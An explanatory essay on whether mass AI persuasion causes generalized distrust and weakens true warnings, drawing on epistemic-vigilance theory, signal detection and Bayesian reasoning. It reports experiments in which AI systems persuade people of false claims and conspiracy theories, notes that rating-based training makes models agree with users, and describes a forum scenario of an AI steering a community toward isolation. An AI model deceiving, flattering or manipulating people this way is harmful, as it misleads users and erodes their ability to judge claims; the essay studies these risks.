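# Does mass AI persuasion make people distrust everything? Generalized distrust and the fate of true warnings

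## What is generalized distrust, and how could AI persuasion cause it?

Generalized distrust is lower belief in all messages or sources, whether or not they are reliable. Someone who catches a tabloid in falsehoods and stops believing it shows targeted distrust, but the distrust is generalized if they also stop believing the health ministry and the weather service. Mass AI persuasion means messages or conversations that AI systems produce in large numbers to change what people believe or do. Some researchers and commentators fear that it will cause generalized distrust, and that people will then disbelieve true warnings from experts.

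The strongest version of the claim assumes that AI systems can make a compelling case for any conclusion, true or false, and that everyone knows this. Hearing a compelling case for something is then no longer a reason to believe it, because an equally compelling case would have appeared if it were false. Sensible people therefore stop being persuaded by arguments. They dismiss an epidemiologist with a sound argument for closing schools just as they would a crank, and the most careful listeners are the first to do so.

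*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, defends something close to this. It predicts that AI will far exceed humans at persuasion within our lifetimes, and argues that technical problems in training mean such systems may well not be reliably truthful. An abundance of persuasive AI arguments would then undermine people's warrant for whatever they come to believe through argument. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think that one's evidence does not support a claim, rather than evidence that the claim is false. The thesis concerns what people would be entitled to believe. Whether they would actually stop believing is a question for psychology, and they could easily keep their beliefs, since people already hold plenty without warrant.

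### Where the worry came from

The worry is older than today's chatbots. *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis* (Warzel, 2018) profiled Aviv Ovadya, an engineer who expected a wave of cheap tools for faking reality and spoke of "reality apathy" as one result. The summary in getAbstract's *Infocalypse Now* explains that people who cannot tell real content from fake may develop this apathy and turn away from information platforms altogether. In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, Ovadya (2018) asked which would hurt civilization more, "no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies".

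Ovadya had forgeries in mind, such as a video of a world leader ordering a nuclear strike, or a spouse's voice on the phone asking for a bank password. One proposed remedy was a technical stamp to prove that a camera captured a video at a particular time and place. Misleading arguments are harder to address this way, because a chatbot can build one entirely out of accurate facts, and a stamp certifying that a human wrote the text would not show whether the reasoning is sound.

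The concern has also moved into the mainstream of AI research. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a paper with thirty authors, describes risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. It traces these risks to AI's place in the infrastructure through which people think, which includes much more than forged videos.

### A chain of five steps

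To get from persuasive machines to ignored experts, five things have to happen:

1. AI persuasion becomes common.
2. People notice.
3. They discount messages that they think an AI wrote.
4. The discount spreads to honest messages.
5. True warnings go unheeded.

Any of these can fail while the earlier ones hold, and each is a matter of degree. If people trust AI text slightly less, and half of that drop carries over to human text, their trust in the expert won't fall much.

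AI persuasion is almost certainly becoming more common. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. AI also writes a growing share of social media posts. Skill is no longer the obstacle, since the systems tested in the paper beat champion debaters, but reach might be. The participants were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Outside a study, a persuasive model would still have to find people willing to talk to it for that long.

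Whether people notice AI persuasion is less certain. They may meet manipulation and miss it. In the same experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. People can also grow suspicious without meeting any AI persuasion, because they have read about it in the news, and they can suspect the wrong target. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines reviews on Amazon, where AI-written books aren't labeled and readers form suspicions anyway. The rest of the chain depends on how much AI persuasion people think there is, so in principle press coverage alone could start it.

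The evidence on whether people discount messages they believe are AI-written appears to conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI persuasion limits itself because people dismiss arguments they recognize as machine-made, but they call the evidence for this weak, since labeling a message as AI-written has not reduced its persuasive effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a set of 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust. Both findings can be right, because a reader may trust an author less and still be persuaded by the argument.

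The spread to honest messages matters most, because without it the distrust isn't generalized. If readers distrusted only AI text, and AI text were less reliable than the rest, they would simply have become better judges. The Amazon study points to a pattern that earlier researchers named the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human writing. In a marketplace where nobody can verify who wrote what, readers can come to suspect any title, including honest ones. It seems that anything that helps readers tell the two apart, such as a known author or a personal acquaintance, should therefore limit the damage. If so, readers would distrust what comes through that channel, but not everything they hear.

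Finally, a warning that has lost some credibility may still work, because people act on the stakes as well as on what they believe. A parent who thinks a recall notice for a car seat is probably a scam may still take two minutes to check the serial number. People ignore true warnings only if their belief falls a long way or the recommended action is burdensome, as it is with many expert warnings.

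### Disbelief, uncertainty, inattention, withdrawal

Someone who predicts that the public will "stop believing anything" could mean any of four things.

Disbelief, the judgement that a message is false, is easy to confuse in experiments with uncertainty, the absence of a judgement. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation. Most of those viewers wrote afterwards that they felt scared and did not know "what to believe anymore", which is uncertainty. But they then had to answer yes or no to whether the event in each news item had ever occurred, so even viewers who were unsure were counted as believing or disbelieving it. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter treats uncertainty as the central problem, saying that convincing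 fakes do their damage by leading people to recognize, correctly, that it is hard to tell what is real, after which they retreat.

Inattentive people never register the message. Web designers call one form of this banner blindness, the failure to notice page elements that look like advertisements. Inattention need not lower trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers warning of possible errors in AI output did not substantially reduce trust in it, and suggests banner blindness as one possible reason. If so, people who overlooked the warnings kept trusting the output too much.

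Withdrawal means leaving the news, or the debate, altogether. This is what Ovadya's "reality apathy" describes.

The differences between disbelief, uncertainty, inattention and withdrawal matter when someone has to deliver a true warning, such as that a town's water is contaminated. A resident who disbelieves the warning has heard it and might be persuaded by a published test result. An uncertain resident waits for confirmation and drinks the water meanwhile. Better evidence doesn't help a resident who scrolled past the warning, and one who gave up on local news last year has to hear about it from someone else. The four also call for different research. A study that pays people to rate headlines can detect disbelief, and uncertainty if the answer scale allows for it, but it can measure almost nothing about inattention or withdrawal because it pays people to take part and read the headlines.

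### Telling scepticism from discernment

A reader who believes less has improved if she rejects more false claims while accepting as many true ones as before. Researchers use signal detection theory to distinguish this improvement from blanket scepticism. The theory goes back to a 1947 memorandum on radar, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, applies it to news.

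The idea is that every claim strikes a reader as more or less plausible. True claims strike her as more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap: some truths sound absurd and some falsehoods sound fine. She sets a cut-off and believes whatever lies above it. Two numbers then describe her. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average plausibility of true claims and that of false ones, in standard deviations. It measures discernment. The second, the criterion c, says where she puts her cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It measures response bias, her overall leaning toward answering "true" or "false". The formulas are:

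d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of true claims she believes (hits), and FA is the share of false claims she believes (false alarms). The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about +1. A positive c means she leans toward disbelief.

A reader who believes 80 of 100 true claims and 30 of 100 false ones has a d′ of about 1.37, since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52. Her c is about −0.16, a slight lean toward believing. The table compares this starting point with two possible changes.

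| | True claims believed | False claims believed | d′ | c | Correct judgements out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 | 30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 150 |
| More sceptical | 63 | 15 | 1.37 | +0.35 | 148 |
| More discerning | 80 | 15 | 1.88 | +0.10 | 165 |

A researcher who tested her only on false claims would see the same improvement in both cases, with the number she accepts falling from 30 in a hundred to 15. But in the sceptical case she has only raised her cut-off for accepting a claim, and she tells true from false no better than before. She now rejects 37 true claims in a hundred, up from 20, and if those claims are warnings, she ignores them.

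Whether the sceptical change is a mistake depends on what she reads. She now believes 17 fewer of every hundred true claims and 15 fewer of every hundred false ones, so if both kinds of error matter equally, the change helps only when more than about 53 percent of the claims she meets are false. Tulin and colleagues cite estimates that the vast majority of the information in an average news diet is accurate. If she reads 90 true claims and 10 false ones, her correct judgements fall from 79 to about 65.

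Many studies measure discernment as the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones, but a change of cut-off alone can widen that gap without the person getting any better at telling true from false. If someone goes from believing 98 percent of true items and 50 percent of false ones to believing 84 percent and 16 percent, the gap grows from 48 points to 68, but d′ stays at about 2.

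The disinformation video in the Canadian experiment is a real case of the problem. It raised the odds that a viewer would call a news item fake by 16 percent compared with people who saw no video. The effect did not differ detectably between genuine and false items, and d′ did not improve. (Their c runs the other way, with negative values for scepticism, and on that index alone the differences between groups were too small to be statistically significant.)

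People also seem to start out somewhat sceptical. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants clearly rated true news as more accurate than false news, but they made more mistakes by doubting true items than by accepting false ones. Some of this scepticism may come from the experiments themselves, since asking people to judge accuracy can make them suspicious.

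### The opposite worry

Many observers fear the reverse, that people will trust AI too much. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, warns that people increasingly take in automated summaries and synthesized answers instead of searching for sources and weighing the evidence. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports a result that complicates the causal chain from AI persuasion to distrust. Participants talked with an AI that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory they found partly credible. Trust in generative AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the AI argued for the conspiracy and by 0.37 when it argued against. The difference between the groups is small, and the researchers had not preregistered the comparison. Still, people who talked with a misleading AI came to trust AI more,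 perhaps because it was agreeing with them.

Both worries can be right, about different people or different channels. In the experiments in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, coverage of misinformation lowered people's trust in news on social media and raised their trust in print. Distrust of one channel may also increase trust in another. *It's all fake news* (Rasul et al., 2025) suggests that people who think the news media spread falsehoods may turn to AI as an alternative. A reader could set a strict cut-off for strangers' posts and a lax one for the chatbot she opens herself. Whether she boils her water would then depend on what the chatbot tells her, and a survey that asked how much she trusts "information online" might record no change.

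## How do people decide what to believe?

Whether mass AI persuasion would make people distrust everything depends on how they decide what to believe. In the most developed account of this, *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from other people.

### Why communication needs checking

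A listener wants true and relevant information, but a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener, and a false message may do that best. If listeners believed everything, speakers would lie whenever it benefited them. Listening would then do people more harm than good, and over evolutionary time they would stop listening.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the paper, gave an example of such a breakdown in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. A foetus benefits from getting more of its mother's resources than it is in her interest to give, and both release hormones to influence the amount. Because the foetus has no honest way to signal how much it needs, the hormones reach huge levels and the mother gives no more than she otherwise would. If exposure to persuasion led everyone to ignore it, the result would look similar, with persuaders sending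 more and more messages without gaining influence.

Some invented numbers show how bad the messages would have to get. Suppose that believing a true message brings a listener 1 unit of benefit and believing a false one costs her 4. If she believes everything, she comes out ahead only when more than 80 percent of messages are true. A more careful listener, who believes 80 percent of true messages and 30 percent of false ones, comes out ahead when more than 60 percent are true. In general, listening pays when

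p / (1 − p) > (FA / H) × (L / G)

Here p is the share of messages that are true, H and FA are again the shares of true and false messages she believes, G is the gain from believing a true message, and L is the loss from believing a false one.

AI persuasion could push her toward ignoring everything in two ways. It could lower p, or it could make false messages as convincing as true ones, in which case FA would equal H and her threshold would return to 80 percent. But she can make this calculation separately for each kind of source she can recognize, so lies on one channel give her a reason to leave that channel but not to stop listening to her doctor.

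### Who is speaking, and does it fit?

People check whether a source is competent and honest, and both can vary with the topic and the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you might trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging each speaker on each topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues cite, participants judged how trustworthy a face looked after seeing it for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. Children also make better-founded checks from an early age. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before, and by age four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will tell them something false.

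People also check the content. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, so people often notice a contradiction without extra effort. How a listener responds depends on how much she trusts the speaker and how sure she is of her own belief. If a drunk in the street tells her there is a white elephant around the corner, she dismisses it. If an acquaintance she took for 22 says he is 29, she corrects herself. The choice is harder when a trusted source contradicts a firm belief, because she has to either trust the source less or become less sure of her belief. An expert with a surprising warning often puts listeners in this position, and may lose credibility by giving it.

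A speaker can sometimes persuade a wary listener by giving an argument. Suppose Andy doubts that Steve has a girlfriend. Barbara thinks Steve does, but she just mentions that he keeps visiting New York. Andy can then draw the conclusion himself, without taking her word for it. Sperber and Mercier think reasoning exists largely so that speakers can convince wary listeners and listeners can judge whether to be convinced. But Andy still has to believe that the visits happened. Similarly, when a chatbot argues from the results of a drug trial, the listener can judge whether the conclusion follows, but she usually takes the results on trust.

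People can be vigilant without being distrustful. Sperber and colleagues call vigilance the opposite of "blind trust" and compare it to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because everyone is half-consciously watching where the others are going. Similarly, someone who becomes more careful about AI text may still trust people as much as before, and may even use AI more because she feels able to catch its mistakes.

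### Stubborn rather than gullible

Mercier now calls the idea "open vigilance", to stress that people can be open because they check what they are told. He notes that chimpanzees generally pay no attention when a human tries to help them by pointing at something. If our ancestors were like that, they began closed and opened up as they got better at checking. He therefore rejects the common picture of an arms race, in which humans began gullible and grew sceptical as liars grew cleverer. In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, he compares openness to information with diet. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves, while rats and humans will sample almost anything and therefore have to watch for what makes them ill.

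The two views differ on what happens when people can no longer check what they hear. On the arms-race view, a tired or overloaded listener would believe anything. On Mercier's view, she falls back on the older, closed state and keeps the beliefs she has, "becoming not more gullible but more stubborn". His main example is the Korean War. Of about 4,400 captured Americans, 23 chose to go to China afterwards, which *The New York Times* took as proof of brainwashing. Mercier thinks the number of real converts was probably zero, because these men had collaborated in the camps and expected courts-martial at home. The case is good evidence that exhausting people does not convert them, but the guards were open enemies, so it may not apply to a friendly chatbot.

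Mercier also holds that people more often reject good information than accept bad information. He points out that vaccine refusers and people who think an election was stolen have all heard the correct version and rejected it. That is true, but they have also accepted a false version, so these cases are equally examples of both mistakes. Pfänder and Altay's pooled experiments support his claim better, because participants doubted true news more often than they believed false news.

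If the open vigilance account is right, mass AI persuasion should make people less likely to change their minds. Mercier says that people already face a barrage of information, often can't tell where it comes from, and can't argue with whoever sent it. He thinks it is sensible in those conditions to ignore most of what contradicts your views. AI-written posts add to the barrage and make its origin harder to tell.

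A stubborn person still accepts whatever fits her views, including falsehoods, and rejects truths that don't fit. If Mercier is right, mass AI persuasion would take almost no credibility from a reminder that smoking causes cancer, but it could take a great deal from a warning about an unfamiliar chemical in the tap water. This effect is narrower than generalized distrust, but it would weaken the warnings people most need, since a warning that everyone already believes adds little.

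Conversation with a chatbot differs from one-way persuasion because a person can object and get an answer. Mercier reports that a good argument quite easily changes the minds of people who are confidently wrong about a logic puzzle. Politics has fewer demonstrably correct answers than logic, but his theory still allows for AI that persuades people by arguing well.

People might also believe a claim simply because many others seem to. Sperber and colleagues concede that vigilance works best face to face and is "short-sighted" about ideas that spread through a whole population. Agreement among a thousand people is good evidence only if they reached their view independently, which listeners seldom check. Someone running a thousand AI accounts could exploit this, leading people to believe too much rather than too little.

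### How far does a false alarm spread?

Vervet monkeys can stop trusting a caller about one danger while still trusting it about another. They give different alarm calls for different predators, and they run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm but look up or run into bushes when they hear an eagle alarm. The biologists Cheney and Seyfarth (1996), in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, describe experiments, first published in 1988, in which they repeatedly played a monkey the same individual's leopard alarm with no leopard nearby. She soon stopped responding. When they then played her that individual's eagle alarm, she reacted as strongly as if an eagle were overhead.

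A further experiment used two calls that vervets give when they meet a neighbouring group. The calls, a "chutter" and a long trill known as a "wrr", sound different but mean roughly the same thing. Once a monkey had stopped responding to an individual's false wrrs, she responded just as weakly to the same individual's chutter. Her distrust therefore depended on the call's meaning rather than its sound.

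In both experiments the caller stayed the same, so neither can show whether a monkey who ignores one caller's leopard alarms would ignore another's. Sperber and colleagues cite later work on vervet and rhesus monkeys, and say the monkeys ignored the particular individual that had given false alarms. That suggests the distrust is limited to that caller, though a direct comparison between callers would be stronger evidence. Sperber and colleagues also warn that a monkey may simply treat an unreliable caller's alarms as noise, without first understanding and then rejecting them. The simplest version of this idea does not easily explain the chutter result, because the monkey ignored a sound that nobody had been repeating to her.

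If people responded to false alarms as vervets do, their distrust would stay within one topic. Someone tired of false posts about vaccines would doubt the next vaccine post, even if it were worded differently, but would still heed a flood alert. Vervets also limit their distrust to the unreliable caller, whose voice they recognize. That limit is more fragile in people, because readers of anonymous posts often can't tell one sender from another. If a reader can recognize only "people online talking about vaccines", she will trust the honest ones less too.

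### Do people check at all?

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues in his truth-default theory that people ordinarily believe what others tell them without considering that it might be false. Suspicion needs a trigger, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or a tip-off from someone else. It also tends to be temporary, and people go back to believing when nothing confirms it. The default serves them well because most people are honest most of the time.

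Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to support such a default. Participants read statements about words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the researchers distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had first accepted the statements and needed effort to reject them. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to make that effort, because learning that a Monishna is not a star had no consequences for them. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

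Sperber and colleagues also ask how anyone could notice a reason for suspicion without already being vigilant. Levine's theory can probably accommodate this point, since noticing a trigger might take only very light monitoring. In practice, the two views differ on what people accept when nothing looks wrong. If Levine is right, people barely resist a coherent AI message from a sender with no visible motive. But a news report about AI manipulation would trigger suspicion, so distrust would depend more on the warnings people hear about AI persuasion than on how much of it they encounter.

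The philosopher Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, grants that listeners watch for deception but argues that they rarely catch it. Research on lie detection has found only a few weak cues to lying, and Sperber and colleagues themselves cite studies in which even three-year-olds' lies were hard to spot. Michaelian reasons that if communication is reliable anyway, it must be mostly because speakers are usually honest. Deliberate scrutiny may be very accurate, but it takes effort, so people seldom engage in it.

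The invented numbers from earlier show how this could work. If 95 percent of messages are true, a listener who believes everything gains 0.75 units per message on average. The careful listener gains only 0.70, because she loses more by rejecting truths than she gains by avoiding lies.

Sperber and colleagues maintain that speakers are honest partly because listeners are vigilant, so the two can't be credited separately. They also point out that lie-detection studies mostly test whether people can read a liar's manner, and that it would be more useful to ask how people adjust their trust to the speaker and the topic. Written messages have no manner to read, so that research is a poor guide to AI text. Even so, Michaelian's argument points to a danger that Mercier, in his optimism, overlooks. A human speaker usually cares somewhat about the truth and has a reputation to lose. Someone operating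 ten thousand disposable accounts may have neither concern, and if readers are bad at noticing dishonesty, they will keep believing messages at the same rate as the messages become less reliable. Distrust would come later, when somebody exposed the deception.

### When there is nothing to catch

Even if vigilance works well on people, it might fail on machines. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that conversational AI gets past it without deception. A person who explains a technical subject fluently has usually studied it, and one who helps patiently is giving up time. A language model does both with almost no effort, whether or not its answer is right. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because the fluency and helpfulness are real but don't indicate knowledge or goodwill as they would in a person. The user also sees no motive to be wary of, such as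 a salesperson's commission.

Two other mechanisms can weaken the checks that Sperber and colleagues describe. Training models on human ratings tends to make them agree with their users, so a user who checks an answer for coherence with her own beliefs is unlikely to find a conflict. Users can also leave the checking to the chatbot by asking it whether an argument is sound or a source is reliable.

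Nobody has tested the hypothesis directly, as Maynard acknowledges. The best evidence for its parts comes from older experiments, in which people judged statements truer when they were easy to process, even if they knew the facts. Maynard expects the effect to weaken when users have been warned about the system, know the subject, or are comparing several sources. People may also learn to discount what AI tells them, much as they learned to discount advertising over the twentieth century. The paper's boldest suggestion is that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and are confident that they would notice a problem.

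Maynard leaves aside AI built to manipulate people, which is a large part of mass AI persuasion. The hypothesis applies best to an assistant that people already consult and like. If such an assistant began to favour a product or a political party, its users might still trust it long after they had stopped trusting strangers' posts.

### Where the predictions part

Only Maynard's hypothesis is specifically about AI, so the other rows of this table are inferences from more general theories.

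| | False AI messages | True but surprising warnings | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open vigilance | Mostly fail, unless they fit existing beliefs or come with good arguments | Fail more often, above all from unknown senders | One-way messages from strangers overturning firm beliefs |
| Truth-default theory | Succeed until something triggers suspicion | Succeed, except during spells of suspicion | Suspicion that lasts with no new trigger |
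| Michaelian | Often succeed, because listeners rarely detect dishonesty | Succeed until people learn of the deception | Readers spotting dishonest AI messages unaided |
| Cognitive Trojan Horse | Succeed when a helpful assistant delivers them | Succeed if the assistant endorses them | Users checking fluent AI text as closely as clumsy text |

AI's ability to out-argue champion debaters is weak evidence for choosing between these accounts, because each can explain it. Mercier can attribute it to good arguments, Levine to the lack of anything that triggers suspicion, and Maynard to fluency. Belief in true messages is a better test. If Levine and Michaelian are right, people should keep believing true messages until they hear about the manipulation. If the open vigilance account is right, people who have never caught an AI in a lie could stop believing true warnings earlier, because they face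 too many messages from senders they can't identify. Researchers would miss this if they tested only true claims that people already found plausible, because stubborn readers would accept those as readily as before.

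## Can it be rational to discount every argument?

People who stop responding to arguments may be making a mistake that better information could correct. They may also be right to stop, in which case arguments would have to become better guides to the truth before anyone should listen again. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* gives reasons to think they would be right.

### The argument step by step

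Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes far more persuasive than people are.
2. It isn't reliably truthful, so it argues for false claims as well as true ones.
3. A convincing argument is then almost as likely to turn up for a false claim as for a true one.
4. Finding an argument convincing is therefore no longer much of a reason to believe its conclusion.

The first step looks better supported than it did a few years ago. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each of 275 human persuaders was, and none of the estimates exceeded the AI's average, not even those for elite debaters after coaching. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people about policy questions and donations to charity, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*.

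Evidence also supports the second step. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat humans at leading people to both correct and false answers. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* reports similar success with conspiracy theories.

The third step needs more than this, because AI could argue well for falsehoods but much better for truths. *Just the Facts* (2026) gives some reason to hope that it does. An AI that offered only relevant facts and counterarguments, and wasn't told to persuade, reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points on average. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced it by 3.8 points. Listeners evidently respond to evidence, or to what looks like evidence. But these AIs all argued against conspiracy theories, so the experiment can't show how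 much plausible evidence an AI could find or invent for a false claim.

The fourth step involves undercutting. Suppose your bathroom scale reads 70 kilograms. If the doctor's scale then reads 75, you have a reason to think you don't weigh 70, which philosophers call a rebutting defeater. If you instead discover that the bathroom scale reads 70 both with a suitcase on it and with nothing on it, you have an undercutting defeater. You may well weigh 70 kilograms, but the reading is no longer a reason to think so.

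*An Argumentation Scheme for Debunking Arguments* (2025) adds that the defeater works only if you have no independent evidence that your method is reliable or that the belief is true. Someone with a second scale can still find out what she weighs. The better objections to the argument about AI likewise point to independent evidence.

### Putting numbers on it

How far an argument should move a listener depends on how often true claims come with an argument that convincing, and how often false ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, combines this with what she believed before:

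P(C | A) / P(not C | A) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(A | C) / P(A | not C)]

C is the claim, and A is the event that she hears a convincing argument for it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the argument should not change her belief.

Suppose she gives a 0.3 probability to the claim that a certain food additive damages the kidneys. If 80 percent of true claims of this kind and 20 percent of false ones get a convincing argument, the ratio is 4, and hearing such an argument should raise her belief to about 0.63. Now suppose AI raises the rates to 95 and 90 percent. The ratio falls to about 1.06, and the argument should raise her belief only to about 0.31. She also hears convincing arguments for about 92 in every 100 such claims, up from 38.

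Persuasive AI does this damage only if it makes false claims more convincing. If it raised the rate for true claims to 95 percent and left the rate for false ones at 20 percent, a convincing argument would raise her confidence to 0.67, slightly further than before.

The two rates are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate from signal detection theory, with "believes" replaced by "finds the argument convincing". Her d′ has fallen from 1.68 to 0.36, so she has become worse at telling true claims from false ones. A stricter cut-off is a sensible response and helps a little. In the same bell-curve model, if she sets the cut-off so that only 10 percent of false claims convince her, about 18 percent of true ones still will, and each argument that convinces her should raise her belief to about 0.43.

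The 95 and 90 are invented, and experiments can't easily supply real figures. A researcher who assigns an AI a side can learn whether it persuades people of a falsehood, but not how often people encounter a convincing case for one outside the laboratory. Motivated reasoning, another concern in the paper, makes the real figures even harder to estimate. Someone who wants to believe the additive is safe can ask a chatbot to argue that it is, so the arguments she hears depend on what she requests.

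### An older, human version

The blogger Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, reached a similar conclusion from a case that didn't involve AI. A friend in business had complained that he couldn't find job applicants with the basic skill of accepting a valid argument's conclusion even when it was unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander thought most people were better off without this skill. He had read cranks' books on ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He decided to accept the mainstream view instead of judging such arguments himself. If false arguments in a field convince him as often as true ones, then finding an argument convincing gives him no evidence that it is true.

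This is the calculation above with a ratio of 1, but it applies only in fields where he can't judge the arguments. A professional historian would notice what the crank had left out, and so should keep listening. On this view, ordinary people already discount arguments in many fields, and they are right to. AI would extend this to more fields and more people, perhaps including the historian.

Participants in online forums on AI safety have debated that last possibility. Experts can take strange new ideas seriously because when they find an argument convincing, that is good evidence that it is right. Research would slow down if they could no longer rely on their judgement in this way. One reply is that an AI able to fool every expert would know more than they do, so their judgement would no longer matter much. But an AI that knows more than any historian can still argue for whatever its user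 asks it to.

### Shutting persuasion out

Someone who can't trust her reaction to an argument could refuse to hear it. Users of the same forums have debated at length whether whole communities will do this. In one scenario, a pastor asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. The AI answers that they will lose their faith unless they use AI to protect it, and recommends content filters, lessons for the children and monitoring software. Those who follow the advice keep their beliefs for centuries.

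Those who take the scenario seriously point out that skilled manipulators now focus on rich people because studying a target takes time, but cheap AI labour would make everyone worth targeting. Isolation would also be easier, since AI could supply the community with tutors and novels. Sceptics reply that most people would eventually talk to an honest chatbot, which would gradually change their minds. But a parent who wants to protect a child's faith has the same reason to block an honest chatbot as a dishonest one.

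The Bayesian calculation alone doesn't support isolation. A listener who knows that the ratio is 1.06, and can act on it, can read any argument, because it will raise her probability from 0.30 to 0.31 at most. Isolation helps people who expect to be persuaded against their better judgement. That probably describes many people to some degree, since fluent statements seem truer even to people who know the facts.

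Either policy preserves mistakes. Someone who is wrong about the additive and ignores all arguments will stay wrong. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a self-described work of speculative fiction, depicts AI helping people keep false beliefs indefinitely. This is not a sound objection to discounting, though, because arguments don't become informative just because it would be bad if they weren't. It is a better objection to isolation, which also keeps out laboratory results and anything else people could have checked.

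Discounting also favours old beliefs over new ones. If she came to believe that smoking causes cancer when the likelihood ratio was 4, her belief keeps the support it had then. A warning about a hazard that scientists discover next year will have a ratio of only 1.06. So even if everyone responds rationally, the warnings that lose influence are mostly new ones, as in Mercier's account of stubborn listeners.

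Some participants in the debate prefer filtering messages to blocking them all. Software would read each message first and report what effect the sender seemed to want, and senders would put down a deposit that they would lose if caught manipulating. Supporters hope that a defender with equally good AI can predict a message's effect as well as the attacker can. That seems plausible for false statements of fact, where the filter can point out the error. Filtering is harder in ethics or philosophy, where there is no agreed way to tell a good argument from a manipulative one. A filter that treated every unexpected change of mind as a sign of manipulation would also block honest changes.

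### When a few companies supply the arguments

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher McKenna doubts that it is irrational to let an AI persuade you. Suppose a chatbot gives someone good arguments for cutting taxes on the rich, and after thinking them over she becomes less confident that those taxes should rise. McKenna says this person has simply responded to new evidence. Her rationality depends on how well she handles reasons, not on where she got them. People also lie and make mistakes, so the fact that an argument came from an AI counts against it only if AI is less reliable than people are.

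This conflicts with *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* less than it seems to. McKenna considers a favourable case, in which the AI's deployers offer genuine arguments for conclusions that they endorse or want others to accept. This in effect assumes that the likelihood ratio stays about the same, but the paper's second premise is a reason to think it won't.

His own worry is that AI companies could fill public debate with arguments for one side. Most disputes have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of them all, so people rely on the media, universities and think tanks for a roughly representative selection. The supply of arguments has been limited by the time and effort it takes people to come up with them and spread them. AI removes that limit, but only a handful of companies can build leading models. Those companies could make the selection one-sided even if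 they had good intentions and every argument were sound.

In this situation a listener should be suspicious of the balance of arguments she has heard, rather than of each argument. Suppose she has come across six arguments for building a dam and one against. If the company behind the six would have circulated them even if the dam were a bad idea, she can't learn from the six-to-one count whether to build it. Any of the six may still be a good reason. She should look for the missing arguments. Looking for them would be little use in the world of 95 and 90 percent, where both sides have a convincing case ready.

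McKenna also doubts that AI will become much more persuasive than people, but the newer experiments with expert debaters are strong evidence against that. They don't undermine his main argument, which depends on the quantity of arguments and who controls them. Its weak point is the barrier to entry, because building a leading model takes enormous resources but renting one doesn't. A company that sells to every side also doesn't decide which side floods the debate with arguments. The companies probably have more power through what their assistants tell millions of users by default.

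### Checking the steps, or the speaker

The strength of some arguments doesn't depend on how persuasive their author is. A reader who can follow every line of a mathematical proof needn't care who wrote it, because false claims almost never pass that check. Suppose 95 percent of true claims and 1 percent of false ones come with an argument that survives her check. If she initially gives a claim a 0.3 probability of being true, such an argument should raise that probability to about 0.98.

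Few public disputes are like that. As McKenna notes, most arguments rest on empirical claims that the listener can't assess for herself. Conversation with an AI also moves too quickly for her to look everything up. According to The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025), models told to focus on facts and information made around 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation, which leaves about 24 seconds to check each one.

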